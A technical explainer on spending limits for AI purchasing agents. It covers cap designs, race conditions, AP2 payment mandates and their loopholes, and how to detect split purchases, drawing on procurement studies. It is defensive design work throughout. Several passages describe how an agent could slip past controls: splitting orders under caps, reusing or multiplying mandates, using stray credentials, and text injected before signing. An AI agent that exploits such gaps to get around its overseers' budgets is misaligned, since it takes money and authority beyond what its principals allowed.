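The table below applies four designs to the same February purchases. The four monitor orders come from shops with the same owner and should have gone to the manager as a single $1,800 purchase, but the checker has no record of the shared ownership. The other six purchases are routine. The agent also spent $450 on January 27, when the token bucket was full. The bucket refills at midnight.

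| Date | Purchase | Amount | $2,000 per calendar month | $2,000 in any 30 days | $1,000 plus $50 a day | $800 per seller per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 3 | Supplies, main supplier | $400 | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Feb 5 | Software licence | $420 | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Feb 6 | Desk chair | $260 | Paid | Paid | Refused | Paid |
| Feb 10 | Monitors, shop 1 | $450 | Paid | Paid | Refused | Paid |
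| Feb 10 | Monitors, shop 2 | $450 | Paid | Refused | Refused | Paid |
| Feb 11 | Monitors, shop 3 | $450 | Refused | Refused | Paid | Paid |
| Feb 11 | Monitors, shop 4 | $450 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Paid |
| Feb 17 | Supplies, main supplier | $350 | Refused | Refused | Refused | Paid |
| Feb 26 | Web hosting | $200 | Refused | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Feb 27 | Supplies, main supplier | $200 | Refused | Paid | Paid | Refused |
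| | **Spent on monitors** | | $900 | $450 | $450 | $1,800 |
| | **Routine purchases refused** | | $750 | $350 | $610 | $200 |
| | **Total spent in February** | | $1,980 | $1,930 | $1,670 | $3,430 |

The calendar cap does worse than the rolling one on both counts, partly because it doesn't count the $450 from January, which leaves room for a second monitor order. The rolling cap allows the hosting charge on February 26 only because that $450 drops out of its total the same day. The token bucket blocks the first two monitor orders because it holds only $430, then allows the third a day later, when it holds $480. That purchase leaves it $20 short for the supplies on February 17. All three results would change if the purchases came in a different sequence.

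The per-seller cap allows the whole split order and blocks only the main supplier, which did nothing wrong. If the company knew the four shops had one owner, the cap would allow only one monitor order.

Adding a $500 cap per need to the calendar design would stop three of the four monitor orders and let the February 17 supplies through. The web hosting would still go $80 over the limit. Reserving $200 for hosting would fix that but leave only $1,800 for other purchases, so the checker would refuse the supplies again. Once an unwanted $450 has been spent, the checker has to refuse another purchase unless a person steps in or the cap is higher.

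### Setting the numbers

A company that sets its per-transaction cap first may end up with whatever total spending that cap happens to allow.

1. Start with the tolerable loss, meaning the most the company could lose before someone notices and stops the agent. Suppose this is $2,500.

2. Work out how long stopping it would take. If the manager reviews purchases every two weeks and needs two days to act, the agent could misspend money for 16 days. If she reviews them every 30 days and needs five days, it could do so for 35.

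3. Choose the window with that delay in mind. In 16 days, a rolling 30-day cap can lose its full amount once, and a calendar-month cap can lose it twice. In 35 days the rolling cap can lose it twice as well. With reviews every two weeks and a rolling window, any cap up to $2,500 meets the target. With monthly reviews, the cap would have to be $1,250, which is less than the company normally spends.

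4. Compare the result with legitimate spending, after moving known lumps such as annual renewals into separate grants. The company might choose $2,200, which would refuse something in about 1% of calendar months and somewhat more often with a rolling window. This also leaves $300 for tips and fees, which Stripe warns can arrive later and push spending past a limit. If no cap met both needs, the company should review purchases more often before it accepted a larger loss.

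5. Divide the total only where there is a reason. The main supplier might get a cap of $1,100, other approved sellers $600 each, and all new sellers $500 between them. These caps add up to more than $2,200, which is safe as long as the overall cap also applies. Hosting and shipping might have $300 in reserve.

6. Set the per-transaction cap last. It should cover routine purchases and be a small part of the total, so that one mistake can't use up the month. At $500, the agent would need at least five purchases to exhaust $2,200. At $1,500, it would need only two.

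A monthly cap introduced mid-month should count what the agent has already spent that month. The system in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* does this automatically, applying a new rule to earlier spending in the same window. The agent may then be over its limit as soon as the rule takes effect, so the manager should check the agent's spending so far before switching the rule on.

A change to one limit can undo the reasoning behind another. According to Alacriti's *News Update*, FedNow's default threshold for business customers was $10 million in 24 hours when the feature was introduced. The limit per payment was $1 million, so a business needed at least ten payments to reach the threshold. The limit per payment has since risen to $10 million, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Increases Transaction Limit to $10 Million*. A single payment can now reach the 24-hour threshold, unless a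 bank sets a lower limit or the default threshold has risen too.

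## Enforcing the caps and keeping the running total correct

Suppose several of the company's agents share a $1,000 budget and have already spent $700 of it. Two of them each propose a $250 purchase at the same moment. The limit checker reads a running total of $700 for both requests. Since each purchase alone would bring the total to $950, it approves both, and the company spends $1,200.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of overlapping steps. It can happen even when the seller is honest and nobody has manipulated the agent. The potential overspending grows with the number of simultaneous requests. If ten agents had each asked for $250 at once, the checker could have approved all ten, bringing the total to $3,200.

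### Reserving money before the payment goes out

To prevent the race, the checker makes a reservation, meaning that it sets the money aside before it sends the payment. Call the budget *B*, the amount already paid *S*, the amount reserved for purchases in progress *R*, and the commitment value of the new purchase *V*. The checker approves the purchase only if

*S* + *R* + *V* ≤ *B*

and it adds *V* to *R* as soon as it approves.

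| Step | Without reservations | With reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the requests | $700 spent | $700 spent |
| Agent A asks for $250 | Approved, because the total would be $950 | Approved, with $250 reserved |
| Agent B asks for $250 before A's payment settles | Approved, because the record still shows $700 | Refused, because the total would be $1,200 |
| After settlement | $1,200 spent | $950 spent |

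The comparison and the reservation have to happen in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. If the checker reads the total and writes the reservation in separate steps, two requests can still both read $700 before either writes. A database can do both in a single instruction that adds $250 to the reserved amount only if the new total would be at most $1,000. When two such instructions reach the same record, the database finishes one before it evaluates the other.

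A rolling window takes more care because its total is spread across separate purchase records, each with a date and an amount. Two requests can each add up the last 30 days, find that their own purchase fits under the cap, and insert a new record. Neither request changes a record the other uses, so both can succeed and together exceed the cap. The checker should therefore lock a single record representing the whole budget before it adds up the purchases.

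Most companies will also have several caps, and the checker has to reserve the purchase amount under all of them or none. If an order fits the $800 cap for one seller but exceeds the overall cap, and the checker leaves the reservation under the seller cap in place, it will later refuse a legitimate order from that seller.

### From approval to settlement

The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Calculate the commitment value from the payment request and the seller's terms. Reject any amount that is zero, negative or not a number, with a separate procedure for free trials.

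2. Reserve that value under every cap that applies, and store the reservation with the seller, the need and a unique identifier for the payment.

3. Send the payment with the same identifier, so that the payment provider can recognize a repeated request.

4. When the provider reports the result, move the amount actually paid from *R* to *S* and release whatever the company no longer owes.

5. Compare the records with the provider's statement every day, and look into any payment that has no reservation and any reservation that has no payment.

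The order of steps 2 and 3 matters if the software crashes. If it crashes after reserving the $250, at worst nobody can spend that money until the daily comparison. If it sent the payment first and crashed before recording it, the money would be gone but the total would still show it as available.

| What happens to a $250 payment | Change in *S* | Change in *R* |
|---|---|---|
| The seller collects $250 | +$250 | −$250 |
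| The seller ships part of the order and collects $180, with nothing more due | +$180 | −$250 |
| The provider refuses the payment | None | −$250 |
| The provider does not answer | None | None |
| The seller later refunds all $250 | −$250, once the money arrives | None |

Software most often gets the row with no answer wrong, because releasing a reservation after, say, 30 seconds seems tidy. Suppose the company has spent $700 and the checker releases the reservation for a $250 payment this way. The agent then buys something else for $250, bringing the total to $950. If the first payment was only delayed and now settles, the total reaches $1,200 again, this time without any simultaneous requests.

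The checker should keep the reservation until the provider confirms that the payment failed and can no longer go through. Failing to find the payment isn't enough, as Li's office simulation showed when agents repeated actions that were still in progress. A retry with the original identifier should use the original reservation. If the retry is treated as a new purchase, the checker will refuse it because $700 + $250 + $250 is over the budget.

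A seller can also collect more than the checker approved, as in Stripe's example of a $75 authorization that settled at $92. The checker has to record the full $92 even if that takes the total past the cap, in which case it has to refuse new purchases. For sellers that add tips or fees, it could reserve 125% of the approved amount, which would be $93.75 in this case.

Subscriptions keep part of their reservation for longer. If the agent signs up for a $20-a-month tool and the company counts 12 months of charges, the checker reserves $240. The first charge moves $20 from *R* to *S*, and $220 stays reserved. Later charges draw on that reservation, so they don't count twice. If the company cancels after three payments, the checker can release the remaining $180 once the seller confirms that nothing more is due.

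Similarly, the checker should subtract a refund from the total for the month of the original purchase. Suppose the company has a $2,000 monthly cap, and in February a seller refunds a $400 purchase from January. If the checker subtracts the $400 from February's total, the agent can spend $2,400 on February's purchases. The checker should also never subtract more than the original purchase amount, and it should ignore refunds issued as store credit, since the seller still has that money.

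### How often races happen in practice

Two requests collide only if the second arrives after the software checks a record but before it changes it. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, measured how often this let a single-use payment token go through twice. When one worker process handled every request, no token did. With two processes, tokens went through twice in 30% of trials when the gap between check and change was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. When the two requests were synchronized, the token went through twice every time.

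A company that tests its checker on one process may therefore see no problem until it adds a second to handle more traffic. The fault is in the payment software, so the language model doesn't affect the result.

Louck tested a fix that puts the check and the deduction under one lock, so the software finishes one request before it starts the next. With a budget of 100 units, it approved one of three simultaneous requests for 60 units and refused the other two. A lock in one process's memory doesn't protect against other processes, so Louck gave four copies of the defense a shared database with a conditional update. They let no token through twice in 200 trials. That result alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, but the database never lets two updates of one record overlap, which is a better reason for confidence.

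Louck examined three systems for agent commerce and found 33 vulnerabilities, nine of which were races or other faults in payment records. One of the nine was a budget race in CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents. Its developers fixed it in version 1.4.0 by checking the budget and deducting from it under a lock. Louck proved that the race existed by analyzing the code but did not exploit it on a live server. Six of the nine were in sample code for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a principal write spending limits into a signed mandate.

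### What an AP2 mandate can limit

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2, released in April. Two working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, will continue work on the specification, so details may change.

When the principal won't be there to approve a purchase, they first sign an open mandate that lists the conditions. The agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase, and others compare it with the open one. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the seller checks it. A Payment Mandate covers the money, and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet that releases the payment details, checks it. If the payment uses a card network, the network checks the Payment Mandate too.

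These are the constraints in a Payment Mandate that matter most for spending limits:

| Constraint | What it limits | What the verifier has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| `amount_range` | The size of each payment | Nothing |
| `agent_recurrence` | How often, and optionally how many times, the agent can reuse the mandate | The date of the last use and the number of uses |
| `budget` | The sum of all payments under the mandate | The running total |
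| `execution_date` | The dates on which a payment can take place | Nothing |
| `allowed_payees` | Who can receive the money | Nothing |

Suppose the company signs a mandate for payments of up to $200, once a month, for at most twelve months.

| What the company signs | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| $200 a month, twelve times | $2,400 |
| The same, with a $1,000 budget | $1,000 |
| Two mandates like that, each with its own $1,000 budget | $2,000 |
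| Up to $200 on demand, with a $1,000 budget | $1,000, possibly in one day |
| Up to $200 on demand, with no budget or maximum number of uses | No limit |

The $1,000 budget runs out after five payments of $200. But each budget counts only the payments under its own mandate, so two such mandates allow $2,000 in total. Opening a second grant gets past a total cap in the same way. AP2 has no constraint that limits the sum across mandates.

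The budget also never resets, so it can't impose a limit of $1,000 a month. The company can get a monthly limit by signing a separate mandate for each month, with a $1,000 budget and an `execution_date` range that covers only that month. As with any calendar-month cap, the agent could still spend $1,000 at the end of one month and another $1,000 at the start of the next.

To cap spending over a rolling window, the company would have to define a new constraint, which AP2 allows. But verifiers must reject any constraint they don't recognize, so the new one would work only with providers that had adopted it. Rejecting an unknown constraint is safer than ignoring it, but it would block many legitimate purchases until more providers adopted the new one.

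The documentation requires the maximum number of uses to be greater than or equal to the "current occurrences," which could be misread as counting only earlier payments. A verifier that counts this way compares 12 with 12 after twelve payments and allows a thirteenth, so the agent can spend $2,600 against a $2,400 limit. The count should include the payment under review.

The units are inconsistent too. The documentation defines `amount_range` in cents, but its example uses 100.50, and its example of a $1,000 budget is 1000.00. A company that enters its $1,000 budget as 100000, to match the cents elsewhere, could end up with a $100,000 budget at a provider that reads the field as dollars. Signing a mandate with a small budget and trying to spend slightly more would reveal this error.

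### Split orders and later charges under AP2

AP2 can block one kind of split order. A Checkout Mandate can list the items and the quantity of each, and the seller must reject a cart that doesn't match. If the company signs a mandate for twelve monitors, an order for three fails. According to the documentation, an agent can't divide such a mandate among several checkouts, and any future extension allowing this would have to prevent duplicate orders.

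A further constraint, `reference`, ties a Payment Mandate to one open Checkout Mandate. This lets a checker trace each payment to the original request, which it couldn't do if it saw only four card payments of $450. The protection depends on the company signing one mandate for all twelve monitors. The shopping agent drafts the mandates, and if it drafts four mandates for three monitors each, a principal in a hurry may sign them all.

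The budget works less well for subscriptions because it adds up the amounts in closed Payment Mandates, not everything a deal commits the company to pay. If the agent signs up for the design tool with the $1 first month, the budget records $1. When the seller later charges a stored card without a new mandate, that charge isn't added to the total. The company's own checker still has to calculate the $2,190 before the agent signs.

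A payment with a future date is easier to handle. The verifier has to add the amount to the total when it approves the payment, much like a reservation, even if the money will move next month. But the documentation doesn't specify when to subtract an amount, so providers could differ on whether a failed payment or a refund frees up the budget.

### Who keeps the total, and who prevents double use

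Whoever evaluates the Payment Mandate, normally the credential provider, keeps the running total for an AP2 budget. The credential provider could be the company's bank or the firm that supplies the agent. AP2 also lets a merchant act as the credential provider, so a merchant could be keeping the record that limits what it can collect. A company should choose a provider that gains nothing from a higher total.

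The evaluation rule allows a race condition. The provider compares the new total with the budget and adds the amount after approval, but the rule doesn't require it to do both in one indivisible step. With $700 already spent under a $1,000 budget, a provider that follows the rule but handles requests in parallel could approve two closed mandates for $250 each.

Louck found faults of this sort in AP2's sample code. They include three that appear in both the Python and Go versions: a race when a service redeems a payment token, another race in the file that records recurring use, and a fault in the budget arithmetic that Louck calls an integer underflow. Louck established these three by analyzing code, and the samples are not a live payment service. Google's reward program for open-source vulnerabilities declined the AP2 reports. But developers often start from sample code, and Louck scheduled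 the release of working exploits for October 4, 2026, so a company that has built on the samples should check them now.

A mandate for a single purchase has a different weakness. Suppose the company signs a mandate to buy one monitor for up to $500. The agent finds two sellers and signs a closed mandate for each at $450, which is within the allowed range. Unless the original mandate has a `budget` or `agent_recurrence` constraint, none of its payment constraints require the credential provider to remember the first purchase when it evaluates the second.

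AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing this. The agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates under one open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The same documentation assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a potential attacker, yet one sentence assigns the duty to the part of the agent that the model controls.

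Read literally, the receipt rule would also block recurring purchases, because a successful January payment produces no failure receipt to allow February's. Developers will have to decide how the two rules fit together, and different developers may reach different answers.

Elsewhere, the documentation suggests a better arrangement, in which deterministic code can verify each closed mandate before anyone signs it. The company can build its limit checker into that step. The checker, not the model, would hold the agent's signing key and would sign only after reserving the money. Two closed mandates for one monitor would then need two signatures, and the checker would refuse the second. The company should also ask its credential provider to commit in the contract to rejecting overlapping mandates.

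### The risk of reusing a mandate

*Beyond the Mandate*, the security analysis that described the $50 purchase with an $80 limit, recommends that verifiers of AP2 mandates accept a closed mandate for only one payment. They should accept an open mandate for several payments only if its recurrence and budget constraints allow it and every cumulative limit still holds. This is stricter than AP2's own "MAY" because it makes the verifier responsible for detecting reuse.

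The paper lists 48 threats and scores each from 0 to 10. Reusing a mandate scores 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with several. The score is higher with several because they can use the same authorization at the same time. Both scores are medium, just below the high band that starts at 7.0.

That rating understates the risk to a budget. Each score is the average of a conventional severity rating and a rating of how much the attack depends on features of AI agents, reduced slightly because nobody has yet seen the attack in production. Reuse has a severity rating of 8.9. Planting misleading text in what an agent reads before it signs has a lower severity rating, 8.3, but its overall score is 7.2 because it relies more heavily on the language model. A flaw that ordinary software can exploit is just as serious for someone protecting money.

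The researchers built demonstrations only for the eight threats in the high band, which did not include reuse. They worked on their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their list includes related threats below that band, such as race conditions that leave two agents with conflicting records of a purchase, and old receipts that let an expired authorization settle.

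In the $80 case, the merchant's quote left out the payee, so the agent drafted a mandate with no `allowed_payees` constraint. This matters for caps on individual sellers because the money could have gone to anyone. *Beyond the Mandate* recommends that the screen where the principal approves a mandate show the exact maximum and say plainly when payees are unrestricted. The software behind the screen should refuse a maximum above the principal's limit. A company could also refuse to sign any reusable mandate without a budget.

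### Other payment systems

Other systems keep the total in different places. Stripe keeps it with the card, and Fireblocks keeps it in the service that signs payments from a digital wallet. Such a wallet can pay through x402, a protocol for buying data and services one web request at a time. Some blockchain wallets offer spend permissions, which let an app withdraw up to a set amount each period. In the UK, a customer can authorize a provider to start variable recurring payments from their bank account, within limits that the bank checks.

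| System | Per payment | Per period | Per payee | Total | Do a seller's later charges count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 version 0.2 | Yes | Only with a new mandate for each period | Yes, with a separate mandate for each payee | Yes, for each mandate | Only if each one comes with a new closed mandate |
| Stripe cards | Yes | Yes | By type of seller, or in the company's own software | Yes | Yes, as each charge arrives |
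| Fireblocks wallet with x402 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The wallet's balance | The seller needs a new signed payment each time |
| Wallet spend permission | No separate limit | Yes | One app for each permission | The limit per period times the number of periods | Yes, as each withdrawal happens |
| UK variable recurring payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | The limit per period times the number of periods | Yes, as each payment arrives |

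A "yes" in the last column means only that the system counts a later charge when it arrives, not when the agent agrees to it. The company therefore needs its own checker for commitments, with the provider's limit as a backstop.

The last two systems have no separate limit on the total, so the total is capped only if the authorization has an end date. A UK customer who authorizes £200 a month for a year, for example, has agreed to at most £2,400.

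Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens that each stand in for a card number and belong to one agent. If the company gives five agents their own tokens for the same card, it should ask the card's issuer whether a $1,000 limit applies to the card or to each token. If it applies to each token, the agents can spend a total of $5,000.

### Dividing a budget among agents

Suppose an agent with a $2,000 budget asks three others to buy furniture, software and monitors. If the payment system copies the budget to each of them, the four agents can spend $8,000. If it moves $500 to each, the first agent keeps $500 and the total stays at $2,000.

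AP2's current specification doesn't cover delegation between shopping agents, so the company has to keep this account itself. For each agent, the checker can store the amounts remaining, reserved and spent. The amounts for all four agents should always add up to $2,000, and a daily check of that sum would expose copied budgets and lost records.

An agent that finishes its task should return any money it hasn't spent or committed to a pending payment. Suppose the furniture agent has spent $300 of its $500 and has a $150 payment pending. It can return $50. If it returned $200 and the payment then settled, the agents could spend $2,150 between them, instead of $2,000.

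Moving budget between agents needs the same indivisible step as a purchase. To move $500, the checker has to subtract it from one agent's budget and add it to the other's in a single transaction. Otherwise, a crash halfway through could leave the $500 in neither budget or in both.

Negative amounts are the other danger, as in the early version of Concordat. A naive check tests only whether the transfer exceeds the remaining budget. With $2,000 left, a transfer of −$300 passes, and subtracting it raises the budget to $2,300. The check must also require an amount above zero. The integer underflow on Louck's list is a related error, in which a subtraction gives a result below the smallest number a format can hold. In some formats, the result wraps around to a very large positive number. The checker should therefore compare before subtracting, and its stored totals should never be able to fall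 below zero.

Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget limits the damage a faulty one can do. A retry loop like those in Khan's reports could use up only the software agent's $500. But dividing the budget also causes more false declines, so the agents could instead reserve money from a shared $2,000 budget, with a limit of perhaps $800 each. The checker then has to reach the shared record for every purchase, and refuse the purchase if it can't.

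### Totals spread over several cards or wallets

A payment provider can add up only the payments that pass through it. If a company has a card, a digital wallet and a bank payment arrangement, each with a $2,000 monthly limit, its agents can spend $6,000 a month without exceeding any of the limits.

This can happen even with one AP2 mandate. A mandate can list several payment methods, such as a card and a bank payment service, and each may have a different credential provider. The `budget` rule requires the verifier to track everything spent under the mandate, but it doesn't specify how two providers would share that record. If each counts only what it has approved, the two could together approve $2,000 on a $1,000 budget. Until providers have a way to exchange totals, a mandate with a budget should name only one payment method.

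For everything else, the best solution is to send all payments through one checker, whichever card or wallet they use. The company can enforce this by keeping the payment credentials in the checker, where the agents can't read them. An agent that finds another working credential, as Improvado's agents did, can make payments that the total misses, so the company also has to remove old cards and keys from the places its agents can reach.

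If one checker isn't practical, the company can divide the limit between its providers. It might allow $1,000 on the card, $600 in the wallet and $400 by bank payment. Total spending can't exceed $2,000 even if the three providers never communicate, but an $800 order from a seller that takes only bank payments will fail. The company could move unused allowance between providers, as long as it lowers one limit before it raises the other. Otherwise, the limits would add up to more than $2,000 between the two changes.

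Adding up the statements is the weakest option, because it finds overspending only after it has happened. If statements arrive daily, the agents can use every provider's full limit before anyone sees the combined total. It is still worth doing, because it reveals cards and subscriptions that the checker doesn't know about.

The checker has to avoid counting money twice when it adds up the accounts. If the company moves $500 from its bank account to the wallet and the agent then spends it, the company has spent $500, not $1,000. The checker should record the first movement as a transfer and count only the purchase, but only if the company has listed the wallet as its own. Otherwise, an agent could label a payment to a seller as a transfer and keep it out of the total.

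A running total that covers purchases in several currencies has to be kept in one of them. With $1,700 spent against a $2,000 cap, the checker can convert a €250 order into dollars at the current rate, reserve a few percent more in case the rate moves, and correct the figure when the payment settles. If each currency had its own limit, as in *AESP*, the agent could spend up to the sum of all the limits.

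## Reviewing purchases that pass every cap but look linked

Suppose the company has set the caps from earlier: $500 per purchase, $2,200 in any 30 days, $1,100 for its main supplier and $600 for each other approved seller. Its agent needs nine monitors at $150 each and buys three from each of three approved sellers. Each $450 payment is under the per-purchase and seller caps, and the $1,350 total is under the 30-day cap, so the limit checker approves all three. As with the twelve monitors earlier, the manager never sees the purchase as a whole.

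Caps low enough to stop a split purchase would also stop many ordinary ones. Instead, software can search the payment records for groups of charges that look like one purchase and flag them for a person to check.

### Signals that payments belong together

| Signal | How to compute it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount just under the cap | Divide the amount by the cap and mark anything from 90% up | Many products cost $499 |
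| Short interval | Compare the days since the last similar purchase with the usual gap | Two new employees started |
| Same owner behind several sellers | Match bank accounts, tax numbers and addresses | The sellers use the same marketplace |
| Items that only work together | Check past orders and the seller's list of required parts | A part broke and needed replacing |
| New recurring charge from a recent seller | Mark any repeating charge from a seller first paid in the last 60 days | The staff tried a tool and liked it |

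The company can find items that belong together by counting how often it bought them for the same project. Suppose it bought memory for 10 of its last 200 projects and a server case for 8. If the two were unrelated, about 0.4 projects (10 × 8 / 200) would include both. If six projects included both, that would be 15 times as many as expected by chance, so the checker should treat the items as linked. New products have no purchase history, so the seller's list of required parts is also useful.

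A round cap such as $500 weakens the first signal, because sellers often set prices like $499. With a cap of $485, a payment of $484 would be harder to explain as ordinary pricing.

Someone can also get a large purchase past a cap by raising the cap first. IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for corruption investigators, describes project officials who raise the limit for contracts awarded without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. The company should log every change to a cap and review any large purchase made soon afterward.

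### One rule applied to seven payments

A simple rule uses only two of these signals. For each new payment, the checker adds up that payment and any others from the previous seven days that share its item type or its seller's bank account. If the total exceeds the $500 per-transaction cap, the checker flags the new payment.

The table applies the rule to all the agent's payments in a 30-day period. They total $2,114 and pass every cap. The care plan counts as 12 monthly charges.

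| Date | Seller | Purchase | Amount | Sum under the rule | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2 | Main supplier | Toner | $180 | $180 | No |
| Mar 3 | Seller A | Three monitors | $450 | $450 | No |
| Mar 5 | Seller B | Three monitors | $450 | $900 | Yes, correctly |
| Mar 6 | Seller C, same bank account as B | Mounts for the monitors | $110 | $560 | Yes, correctly |
| Mar 6 | Main supplier | Desk chair | $330 | $510 | Yes, wrongly |
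| Mar 16 | Seller D | Three monitors | $450 | $450 | No, a miss |
| Mar 20 | Seller A | Monitor care plan, $12 a month | $144 | $144 | No, a miss |

A 30-day window would catch both misses, but it would also flag most orders from the main supplier, which normally sells the company $1,100 of goods a month. A 30-day window for matching item types and a seven-day window for matching bank accounts work better. The rule then catches the third monitor order, which brings the sum to $1,350, and the signal for new recurring charges catches the care plan.

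In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) applied a similar rule to about 115,700 Colombian government contracts. They counted contracts as split if the same buyer offered them within seven days of each other and they had the same type, similar durations, and values within 30% of each other. Requiring similar values would remove the false alarm about the chair, but it would also miss the mounts. Ivars and Olave Cruz call their rule naive because an official can split a contract into unequal parts or spread it over the year.

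### What clustering below a threshold shows

If people avoid a threshold, more purchases than expected will fall just below it. Economists call the surplus "excess mass." To measure it, they have to estimate how many purchases would have fallen in that range without the threshold.

Palguta and Pertold (2015) did this for the Czech Republic in a draft paper, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*. A reform in July 2006 let officials choose which firms to invite to bid, provided they invited at least five and the contract's estimated value was below a new threshold. The officials made the estimates themselves. The data cover more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, worth about $52 billion.

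They sorted the contracts into bins 250,000 Czech crowns wide (about $12,500) and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bins just below the threshold. The curve's height in those bins gave the expected number of contracts. Excess mass is then

*b* = (observed contracts − expected contracts) / average expected contracts per bin

For construction, *b* was 9.35, meaning the surplus was more than nine times the number of contracts expected in one bin. For services, *b* was 3.03, and for goods it was 2.00. The surplus totaled 1,364 contracts, about 11% of those awarded under the simplified procedure.

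This method assumes that the curve would be smooth without the threshold, but thresholds are often round numbers, which people favor anyway. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared each bin with the same bin before the reform. The number of contracts in the last bin below the threshold had risen by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The published article, *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), also reports clustering in all three categories, with less in goods.

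A company with many agents can make the same calculation. Suppose its agents make 1,000 payments in a year, and the nearby price bands suggest that about 30 should fall between $450 and $500. If 90 do, the surplus is 60 and *b* is 2. The cap is affecting what the agents buy or what sellers charge. But the count doesn't show which 60 payments are extra and which 30 would have been there anyway, so the manager can't use it to judge any single payment.

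The calculation is also weak for a single agent. At the same rate, an agent that makes 240 payments a year would have about seven in that band. Chance alone would produce 13 or more in about 3% of years, so the count would have to nearly double before it was much evidence of linked purchases.

A surplus can also arise without splitting, when officials understate a contract's value. If the threshold is $7,112, an official who expects a contract to cost $7,250 can write down $6,900. To separate this from splitting, Ivars and Olave Cruz compared Colombian agencies just below an annual budget line with similar agencies just above it, which had a higher contract threshold. At the lower of the two thresholds that each agency faces, they found 931 surplus contracts, and their rule identified only 124 as splits. They treated the other 807 as contracts with reduced values.

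That may understate splitting. The rule found no surplus of split contracts below the higher threshold, but more contracts were missing above it than there were extra contracts below it. Ivars and Olave Cruz suspect that many of the missing contracts were split in ways their rule couldn't detect.

A payment just under the cap might even be the result of good bargaining. If a buying agent talks a seller down from $520 to $495, the company saves $25.

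Avoiding a threshold has had different consequences in different countries. In the Czech draft, firms with untraceable owners were about three times as likely to win contracts just below the threshold, which suggests that some officials steered work to favored firms. The Colombian study found almost no harm to competition or prices at the lower threshold. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found that Italian administrations led by appointed officials kept public works contracts below thresholds, while those led by elected officials did not. This reduced the number of bidders but had positive effects on several other outcomes. So even if the manager is sure a purchase was split, she still has to find out whether it did harm.

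### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 purchases are parts of split charges, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags nine split purchases and about 50 others, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of purchases that are splits, *d* the share of splits that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent purchases that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is

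*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every split would raise the share of flagged purchases that are really splits only from 15% to 17%. Flagging 1% of innocent purchases instead of 5% would raise it to 48%, because innocent purchases far outnumber splits.

Requiring a second signal can reduce false alarms. If the second signal had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, the two together would flag about eight splits and between two and three innocent purchases, so 77% of alarms would be correct. Real signals are less independent. For example, when an office hires five people, it places several large orders in a few days, which triggers both the amount and interval signals.

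A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. If the manager spends five minutes on each of the 59 alarms, the review takes about five hours. If each of the nine splits caught saves $90, as a volume discount would have on the twelve monitors in the earlier example, the total saving is $810.

Recent work on fraud in agent payments has the same problem with false alarms. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) describes a system that combines a fraud model with checks on each agent's identity, spending limit and permitted purchases. The system rejected 65% of fraudulent payments or sent them to review, and did the same to 1.03% of legitimate ones. Because only about 0.6% of the payments in the dataset were fraudulent, about 27% of the payments it rejected or sent to review would be fraudulent.

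These results are weak evidence about real agents. The card payments came from a data generator, and Ogunsusi added 1,422 simulated agents and five kinds of attack, none of which was a split purchase. The system detected every purchase outside an agent's permitted scope, but the simulation defines that scope, so a rule that checks it should detect them too. The system detected only 72% of attacks in which someone had taken over a legitimate agent. These attacks are closer to the problem of linked purchases because each payment comes from an agent with valid credentials. The paper's counts for its basic fraud model add up to 261,186 payments, about 1,850 more than the stated test set should contain.

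Ogunsusi used simulated agents because few public datasets of real agent payments exist. A company should therefore measure a detector's error rates on its own purchases before relying on it.

### When the IRS treated a pattern as guilt

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to seize bank accounts because their owners' cash transactions stayed just below the $10,000 reporting threshold. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, later examined a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 to see whom the seizures had affected. It published the results in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017).

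Auditors could tell where the money came from in 278 cases. In 252 of them (91%), they found no sign of an illegal source or of any crime besides the alleged structuring. The IRS had established tax violations in 21 of those 252. In the remaining 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

Most of the owners ran businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. Investigators usually interviewed them after taking the money. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered it. Only one of the 252 owners pursued her case to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

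Some of these owners may have deliberately avoided the report, which is illegal even if the money was earned legally, and TIGTA found many of the patterns compelling. But the seizure program was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the pattern was a poor way to find them. A company could make the same mistake by suspending a seller whose invoices are all for $490 when the agent had asked for quotes under $500.

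In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015, but ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that improper handling continued in some cases.

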